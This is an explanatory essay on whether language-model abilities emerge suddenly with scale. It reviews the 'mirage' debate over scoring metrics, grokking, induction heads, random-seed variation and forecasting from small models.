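As with OpenAI's law for pass rates on HumanEval, the formula is smooth, but accuracy can stay close to zero for a long stretch before it climbs. Errors in real sums are not independent, because a missed carry makes the next digit wrong too. The researchers acknowledge this and use the formula only as an approximation.

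Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets the mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.40 to 0.49 earns nothing, but a further rise to 0.51 earns the full mark. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24, so it reflects the whole improvement. The threshold explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test, because a test score is an average over many questions and jumps only if the model crosses the threshold on many of them at about the same scale.

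Small tests can hide an ability that a model already has. If a model's true success rate is a, the chance that it fails all n questions is (1 − a)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but on 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. One BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues analysed, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

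Large gaps between the model sizes tested can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. OpenAI tested no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters. In the figures that Wei and colleagues use, the Gopher series skips from 7.1 billion to 280 billion, a fortyfold increase. The smaller Gopher model scored at about chance on MMLU and the larger one scored above chance, but the score could have risen gradually between those sizes.

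Before 2023, people already suspected that scoring methods contributed to the apparent jumps. According to Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford, the BIG-bench team noticed that accuracy could jump on a task while the loss did not, and discussed whether the choice of measure was partly responsible. Wei and colleagues also wrote that giving credit only for exact answers might hide a series of small gains. Schaeffer and colleagues added specific predictions and tested them.

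### Three tests of the explanation

The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT models, because outsiders could send them questions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers then scored the same answers in two ways. When an answer had to match exactly, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they scored each answer by how many tokens needed adding, deleting or changing to correct it, performance improved steadily.

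They also generated many more problems. On this larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact marking, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. So the smaller models had some ability at these sums that earlier tests were too small to detect.

The claim of a steady rise is based on four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26. A gap that large is as much a reason to doubt that the rise was gradual as to doubt that it was sudden.

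Schaeffer and colleagues used published results to study models they couldn't query. BIG-bench's contributors used 39 preferred metrics for their tasks, and at most five of those metrics produced a jump by the benchmark's own measure of suddenness. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the BIG-bench cases in the list Wei compiled by hand. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped and re-scored its outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

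The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks were scored by exact match or multiple-choice marking, which are both very common. If contributors used them for most tasks, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also make a stronger, related statistical point. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 families of models, researchers have some 88,000 graphs to examine, and a few will show a jump by chance.

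In their last test, they created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen limit, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

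The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and its limitations section states that it does not claim language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Many readers took away this stronger version.

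### How much of GPT-3's jump does scoring explain?

The formula also gives the per-digit accuracy behind the original result, if we assume that a three-digit answer is three tokens, each with the same independent chance of being right. An accuracy of 8% on whole answers then means that each digit was right with probability 0.43, the cube root of 0.08. An accuracy of 80% means a probability of 0.93, and the smallest models' scores of under 1% mean less than 0.22. The tenfold jump in whole-answer accuracy is therefore roughly a doubling in per-digit accuracy, so much of the apparent suddenness comes from marking an answer right only when every digit is right.

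The way answers are marked does not account for all of the jump. Between the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss per digit in this calculation falls from 0.84 to 0.07, a factor of about 11. Kaplan's scaling law for parameters predicts that the same increase in size lowers the overall loss by about 18%. The models therefore improved far faster at sums than at text in general, and a forecaster who knew only the general law would have missed this faster improvement even with a perfectly smooth measure.

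As models grow, their loss on a task can improve smoothly while their answers change in kind. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), by Tom Henighan and other researchers at OpenAI, describes asking models from the GPT-3 family for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, so they had learned that the questions were about presidents but not to distinguish "first" from "second". Only even larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout.

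A smooth measure may also track something other than the ability in question. Wei and colleagues looked at the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. As expected from the Stanford argument, the loss improved with scale even among small models that scored no better than guessing. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together until a certain scale, where they separated and accuracy rose.

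A model's loss and Brier score can both improve because the model becomes less sure of itself. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99 is right half the time, and its average loss is (0.01 + 4.61) ÷ 2, or about 2.3. A second model that gives each option 0.5 has a lower loss, 0.69, and a better Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.49. Yet neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues later saw a similar pattern on their exams. So the smooth Brier scores in the LaMDA test do not prove that the ability was growing smoothly.

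Wei and colleagues also tried partial credit on three tasks that require a written answer, using scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer. The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these scores also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, counts matching runs of up to four words, so it can give zero to a perfect answer of three words. In their simulations, both scores fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. This weakens the evidence from the written tasks but doesn't affect the multiple-choice results.

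### When only the whole answer counts

Wei and the computer scientist Boaz Barak both replied in 2023 that people often care whether the whole answer is right. Wei gave the example of 15 + 23, where an answer of 37 is close but useless. Similarly, a bank payment with one of the ten digits wrong does not reach the right account, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Even if every token had improved gradually, someone waiting for a model to do such work would see a real and fairly sudden change from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, so it would be misleading to call that change a mirage.

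They also reply that finding a smooth measure after the results are in is much easier than choosing one in advance and using it to forecast. To predict in 2019 how well GPT-3 would add, someone would have had to think of testing addition, count the correct digits in smaller models' answers, extend that curve, and convert the result into a rate of fully correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored finished models, so their tests show that the curves look smooth in hindsight. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

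Even with the right measure, small errors in a forecast grow when it is converted from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each of ten tokens right with probability 0.90, give or take 0.05. The chance that the whole answer is right, which is what people want to know, could then be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Still, this reply supports a weaker claim than the original one about emergence. Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted" by extending the results of smaller models. OpenAI made something close to such a prediction for GPT-4 on most of HumanEval, by extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate. Using the logarithm is natural if a program needs many correct tokens, because the formula above makes the logarithm of accuracy proportional to the loss per token. So at least some abilities that look abrupt on an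 ordinary graph are predictable in practice.

### Sharp changes that finer scoring does not remove

Marking can't be the whole explanation, because the loss itself can jump. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a small share of made-up biographies. As they increased the size of the model, it went abruptly from remembering almost none of the biographies to remembering most of them. The change appeared in the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) as well as in the answers.

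Gu and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which has to be divided between web text and biographies. Training lowers the average loss, so capacity goes to whatever lowers it most. In a small network, learning a little more about common web text always lowers the loss more than learning rare biographies. Once the network is large enough, learning the biographies lowers it more, and the network begins to store them. They also found that the share of biographies needed for this switch follows a power law in model size. The change is therefore sharp but predictable, at least in their controlled setting with artificial data.

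*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different reason for a sharp threshold. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. Wei and colleagues had also suggested that a problem requiring a number of sequential steps may need a network with a corresponding number of layers. The argument is sound for the problem it covers, but it applies less easily to GPT-3 and its successors, which already have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps. It also hardly supports the idea that such thresholds are unforeseeable, since anyone who has worked out how many layers a problem requires can predict which networks will fail.

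### Many abilities or one?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that many supposedly emergent abilities reflect a single general skill, picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters. In over 1,000 experiments, they found that most of the supposed abilities faded when they gave no such examples and used models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. They think following instructions draws on much the same skill.

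In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The full model succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It had evidently not learned the task during pretraining and was learning it from the examples in the prompt. For four-digit addition, the corresponding figures were 4%, 14% and about 25%, the last with fewer than a hundred examples.

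Arithmetic fits the account less well than the word puzzles do. Brown and colleagues report that the full GPT-3 did better at arithmetic without examples than any smaller version did with them. Some of the difference between sizes must therefore come from skill at arithmetic itself, or at least from something that does not require examples.

If Lu and colleagues are mostly right, Wei's 137 entries are not all independent, and many may result from one change, better in-context learning. That would make a model's success at each new task less mysterious. But in-context learning could itself appear suddenly, so tracing many abilities to it doesn't settle how abilities develop. It could also be harmful, because a user can put examples of a dangerous task in a prompt as easily as examples of a word puzzle.

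### What should "emergent" mean?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "emergence". In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties nobody could work out by extending what is known about a few of them. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt adapted the idea in 2022, defining emergence as a change in kind caused by a change in quantity. Wei and colleagues start from his definition and narrow it to something researchers can read off a graph of scores against scale.

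David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell think this leaves out what scientists usually mean. In a 2025 paper that Berti and colleagues discuss, they ask for evidence that a system has reorganised itself internally, so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. For a model that adds, the equivalent would be a short description of its procedure, such as how it handles carries, that predicts its answers to new sums without referring to individual parameters.

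They set a higher standard for language models than for gases. Gas molecules are simple and follow simple rules, so any complex order must come from their interaction. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text that already contains complex order, including worked sums. It may do well by reusing patterns from that text, so a high score alone doesn't show that anything new has formed inside it.

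| Meaning of "emergent" | Who uses it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A change in quantity causes a change in kind | Anderson, Steinhardt | New behaviour, however gradually it arrives |
| Larger models have the ability, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller ones' scores gave no warning | Wei and colleagues | Scores from many sizes of model, and a forecast that failed |
| A model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably with scale | Schaeffer and colleagues | The same, with fine-grained scoring and large tests |
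| The ability arises in pretraining without anyone training the model for it | Common usage, according to Berti and colleagues | Tests of a pretrained model on new tasks |
| A simpler internal mechanism explains the behaviour | Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell | Inspection of the network |

Berti and colleagues conclude that a sudden jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. A new mechanism could form gradually, and scores could jump without one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, likewise notes that changes in a model's behaviour and changes inside it need not happen together or be equally abrupt. Most of Wei's 137 abilities have not been tested for emergence in this stricter sense.

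This definition is the best for explaining how a model works, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release the model. If a new model can plan a cyberattack that its predecessor could not, the people responsible for it need to know, whether or not the skill depends on a compact mechanism.

### Which claims survive

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a leap in exact-match scores across a few models of widely spaced sizes is not good evidence that anything changed abruptly. Anyone who reports such a leap now has to check it with a finer score, a larger test and models of intermediate size. Their explanation probably accounts for a large part of the original findings on arithmetic.

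The stronger claim, that underlying ability always improves smoothly and predictably, goes beyond the evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as part of the debate, saying that the underlying measures follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales. Results from four sizes of GPT-3 can't establish that, and the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment are a direct counterexample. Training runs that differ only in their random seed, and evidence about the circuits that form inside networks, also cast doubt on it.

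Wei and colleagues correctly observed that models went from useless to useful at some tasks over a fairly short range of scale. Nobody is known to have forecast those gains in writing beforehand, but it does not follow, as they inferred, that nobody could have. It is hard to establish now how many of the 137 abilities a careful forecaster could have foreseen, because that would take detailed outputs from models such as Gopher, Chinchilla and the first PaLM, whose developers had not opened them to outside researchers when the Stanford group did its work.

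## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

A benchmark records only a model's answers, so a sudden rise in the model's score doesn't show whether anything changed suddenly inside the network. Researchers can check this in small networks by saving copies of the parameters throughout training and analyzing how each copy produces its answers. They have found some abilities that formed gradually before any test detected them, and others that formed within a short stretch of training.

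### Grokking

A student given a multiplication table with half the entries missing can memorise the entries she sees, or work out the rule and fill in the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave small transformers a similar problem, division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The researchers gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use decimal digits.

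The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half of all the possible equations. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little skill on the other half until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy. Power and colleagues call this late improvement grokking.

The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a similar problem about rearranging five objects, the network needed roughly a quarter of the equations to learn the rule. Near that point, each further cut of one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%, so five cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The network never learned some rules. For x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised its training equations, even when they made up 95% of the table. During a long flat stretch, an observer could not tell from the test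 score alone whether the network would learn the rule later or never learn it.

### A circuit that forms before the score rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, memorised them early and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers then worked out from the parameters how the finished network added a and b:

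1. It converts each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k, called frequencies.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for the different frequencies.

The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer, but at any single frequency some wrong answers also come close to 1. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too large gets 0.998, while at k = 35 it gets −0.99. The network used five frequencies, and only the right answer gets a high value at all of them.

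To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously damaged performance, while removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They then used the saved copies to measure how much of the procedure was in place at each point in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums to see how well it did from memory alone. The two measures show three phases.

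- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learns its training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** A circuit, a group of parameters that together carry out a procedure, grows steadily. The restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises, but the loss on new sums stays flat.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised answers fade, and the loss on new sums drops suddenly.

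The researchers attribute the change largely to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. The adding circuit gets the answers right with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that a related theory, in which the two circuits compete, correctly predicted a reverse effect called ungrokking, where a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it trains on less data. Weight decay can't be the only cause, though, because Power's division network grokked without it or a similar constraint after a much longer training run, while Nanda's networks never did.

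The score on new sums therefore jumped long after the network had begun to change. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had found the five frequencies in the finished network. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will come. To get this kind of early warning for a new ability, forecasters would have to know in advance what circuit to look for.

Grokking also depends on conditions that are unusual in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Both losses still dropped sharply partway through training, so the sudden improvement did not depend on a delay between the two. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.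 According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they controlled grokking by adjusting the overall size of the starting parameters.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in real language models involves in-context learning, or learning from the prompt. In the Anthropic paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced this change to a two-step mechanism made of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies information from those with high weights.

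1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's internal description a note of which token came before it.
2. When the current token is A, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to whatever token followed A earlier in the text. If that token was B, the head makes B more likely to come next.

The second head is the induction head. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the software splits "Dursleys" into several tokens, and once a model has induction heads, it predicts the last of them much better from the earlier occurrences. The same rule made models worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they do more than recall familiar phrases.

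Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A larger difference means the model gains more from the extra context. They analysed 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 (in natural logarithms) between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve also shows a bump there, which is rare for a new ability.

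Models with one layer never showed the jump, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two layers. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use information about a token and its predecessor together, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not repeat this on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 saved copies each, so the evidence there is a correlation in time between induction heads and in-context learning.

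Induction heads also leave much unexplained. The difference of 0.4 was about the same in large and small models, but the full GPT-3 gained far more from solved examples than its smaller versions did. Olsson and colleagues note that a constant difference may hide further progress, because a model that already predicts the 50th token well has less room to improve by the 500th.

A network can also learn part of a solution during a flat stretch. In a small experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to give an item one of five labels, using two labelled examples in its prompt. For a time, the network had learned only to choose at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then induction circuits formed, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

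### How many small jumps can produce a smooth loss curve

If networks acquire skills suddenly, it may seem odd that loss follows such a smooth scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the curve is smooth because it averages over a huge number of jumps. Their model makes three assumptions. Knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, which a network either has or lacks. It learns the most useful pieces first. And the share of predictions that need the k-th piece falls as a power law:

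p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

The loss above its floor depends on how often the network needs a piece that it hasn't learned. Adding up those shares for every piece after the n-th gives another power law:

loss − floor ∝ n^−α

Suppose α is 1, so a network needs the second skill a quarter as often as the first and the tenth skill a hundredth as often. Suppose also that a missing skill adds 1 bit to the loss whenever the network needs it, and that the floor is zero.

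| Skills learned | Average loss (bits) | Fall in the loss from the next skill | Fall as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

The network gains each skill in the table all at once. When it gains the 101st, it goes from useless to reliable for someone who needs that skill, but its average loss falls by only 1%. Beyond the first few skills, nobody could see the separate steps in the loss curve.

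If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many skills, which gives a scaling law for size. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, rare skills require more data. With α at 1, the hundredth skill is 10,000 times rarer than the first and requires 10,000 times as much text. In principle, someone could estimate when an ability will appear from how often it is needed to predict the training text, but nobody has such figures for abilities like planning a cyberattack.

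Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that fits their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. They made some subtasks much more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. As the networks got larger or were trained on more data, they learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

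The researchers also examined Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens of real text, where the results were less tidy. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. This pattern would appear if most predictions draw on many separate skills, but also if skills improve gradually. The theory allows for both kinds of curve, so this evidence does little to test it.

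The exponents are a better test. If the exponent for parameters is α, the quantization model predicts an exponent of α/(α + 1) for data, which is always lower than α. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, so the prediction for data is 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for the number of training steps. These results don't rule out that smooth loss can conceal many jumps, but the model's rule about the order and speed of learning is probably too simple.

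### Abilities that need several skills at once

Some abilities could appear late and suddenly because they combine several simpler ones. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and left certain combinations out of the training data. The generators' success on those missing combinations rose suddenly. The researchers' explanation is that an image is right only if every attribute is right, so the success rates for the attributes multiply. The same arithmetic applies to a long answer marked all or nothing, and in both cases a forecaster who tested the components separately would get some warning.

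*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) offers another reason for a sharp rise. It represents skills as points and links each pair that a model can combine, with more links as the model grows. If links form at random, nearly all skills remain in small separate groups until there is an average of one link per skill. Beyond that, one large group forms. It contains a share g of all skills, given by

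g = 1 − e^(−cg)

where c is the average number of links per skill. At c = 1.2 the group contains 31% of the skills, so the chance that it includes all four skills needed for some task is about 1%. At c = 2 the chance is 40%, and at c = 3 it is 78%. Tasks that need skills of varying difficulty improve more gradually, because their score averages several such curves. This is a mathematical possibility, and nobody has counted such links in a real model.

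Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that every piece of text draws on a small random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes in understanding account for the part of its loss above the lowest achievable level. Scaling laws describe how fast that part shrinks with scale. Using these laws and assumptions, they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. They also think "slow emergence" is a better name for what happens on most tasks.

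The result implies that models can do more than repeat combinations of skills from their training text. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four, while Chinchilla's training text had only 1.4 trillion tokens. If a model trained on that much text can handle even a tenth of those combinations, it must be able to handle many it has never seen.

The two results may differ because of the training data. Arora and Goyal assume text in which skills constantly appear in random combinations, so a model can't predict it well without combining them. Okawa and colleagues withheld the combinations they tested from the training data. If so, an ability will arrive late mainly when the training data seldom use its component skills together. That may be true of some unusual professional tasks, but it doesn't follow for every complicated task.

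### The same recipe with a different random seed

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Transformers of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

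At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks generalising well to the longer numbers and others hardly at all. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. But average accuracy rose more gradually, because larger networks were more likely to be in the successful group. A researcher with one run at each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the random seeds.

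There was also a real threshold. The smallest networks all failed, and the group of successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had enough layers or attention heads. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still, so a single run could make the minimum size for an ability look much larger than it is.

The results still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The scoring rule therefore did not create the split, which is evidence against the strong version of the claim that sudden abilities are artefacts of how answers are scored.

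Chance can also make larger networks appear worse. In a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the researchers widened the networks. The successful runs improved throughout, but the average fell and recovered because the proportion of runs that succeeded did. Some of the U-shaped curves found in large language models might have the same cause, though nobody has trained enough of those models to check.

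In a third experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training sentences, most networks with three layers got around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Extra layers made the networks more consistent. With six, most got 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and got zero.

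Zhao and colleagues came closest to a real benchmark in an experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Retraining these models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so they randomised only the last layers and continued training on news mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above 25%.

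This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. All 80 runs started from the same pretrained model, and the gap between the groups mostly reflects whether a model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Still, the distribution of overall training loss across the runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer who checked only that loss would not have noticed the split.

### Learning which tokens to attend to

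*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the cause of this variation in pretrained language models. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten complete training runs with different seeds, and copies of the model were saved throughout each run. The study tested four simple abilities, including repeating a sequence of numbers, continuing a numbered list and working out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them received something.

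All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat the sequence. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. When the ability appeared, the probability that the model gave to the right token jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, certain attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on a few relevant tokens, a pattern researchers call sparse.

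To test whether the new patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of a model that failed a task and the first that succeeded. They inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had much of what it needed except the right attention patterns. They had picked those heads because each one helped on the prompt used in this test, so the effect would probably be somewhat smaller on a new prompt.

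"Suddenly" here means within about 1,000 training steps, the usual gap between saved copies of the model. Pythia models process roughly 2 billion tokens in those steps, so saving copies more often might reveal a steep rise rather than a single jump. The ability also appeared at different times for different prompts of the same task, so a benchmark that averages over many prompts would show a more gradual rise than any one prompt does.

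An artificial task suggests why such patterns take so long to appear. A network was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular earlier bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits is no help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A nearly correct pattern therefore doesn't lower the loss, which stays flat until the network finds the whole pattern and then drops. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task almost immediately.

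Longer inputs made the search harder. In another task, in which each cell of a row depended on its neighbours in the previous row, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps when a row had 512 cells. When their attention was biased towards the right cells, they began to improve after about 100 steps. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified model the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as long to learn from.

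More attention heads helped in both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the right pattern soon. That would explain why scale makes an ability more likely to appear without determining when. They caution that the patterns in their tasks depend on fixed positions in the input, while many patterns in language depend on what the words are.

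### Forecasting a single large run

A developer usually trains its largest model once. If that model is near the size at which some runs gain an ability and others don't, its result partly depends on chance, so a forecast should give a probability. Suppose a run has a 70% chance of scoring 95 and a 30% chance of scoring 5. The average is 68, a score that no run will get. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend separate forecasts for the chance of success and the score of a successful run.

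Past results also become harder to interpret. For example, a developer might train one model at each of four increasing sizes, where the chance of learning some ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. There is a 25% chance that the first three models all fail to learn it. If the fourth then succeeds, the ability will seem to appear suddenly, even though the chance of learning it rose with each size. Another developer using the same recipe might see it at the second size.

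Training many small models with different seeds can reveal that the odds of learning an ability rise with size, which training only one model at each size would miss, but it takes a lot of runs. If ten out of ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The method also can't detect an ability that needs more layers or parameters than any of the small models has.

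It is unclear how much this matters for the leading systems. Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch in only hours on a single graphics card, and the largest model in the Pythia study has 410 million parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. In the experiments, larger networks usually learned a given simple ability more reliably, so today's leading models probably all learn to copy a sequence. Chance should matter most for abilities that a model can only just learn, which are also the ones people most want to forecast. Nobody has published enough full-scale training runs of a leading model with different seeds to show whether their results also fall into two groups.

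## Can small models foretell what a larger one will score?

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train several small models by the same recipe, known as a model ladder, and look for a trend in their scores. One open example is Delphi, which Will Held presented in May 2026. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solves between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The largest, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solves 25.9%. The small models' scores are almost no help in predicting that figure, so researchers have looked for other evidence from small models.

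### Why small models' scores mislead

Small models' scores can't reliably predict a larger model's score unless they show a clear trend. If three small models solve 2, 3 and 3 problems out of 256, curves that reach 5%, 50% or 95% for a much larger model all fit about equally well, so the forecast can be badly wrong. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scores about 12%.

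On multiple-choice tests, weak models score at the level of guessing instead of near zero, and forecasters face a further difficulty. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the Stanford study of mirages, returned to the subject a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the steps by which a scoring program turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

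1. It finds the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, out of all the text that could come next.
2. It divides each probability by the total for the listed options, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. It marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

Forecasting a model's score on multiple-choice questions requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the correct one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model gets the question wrong. The probabilities of wrong options can rise as a model learns what sort of answer fits, much as OpenAI's mid-sized models learned to name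 George Washington as both the first and the second president.

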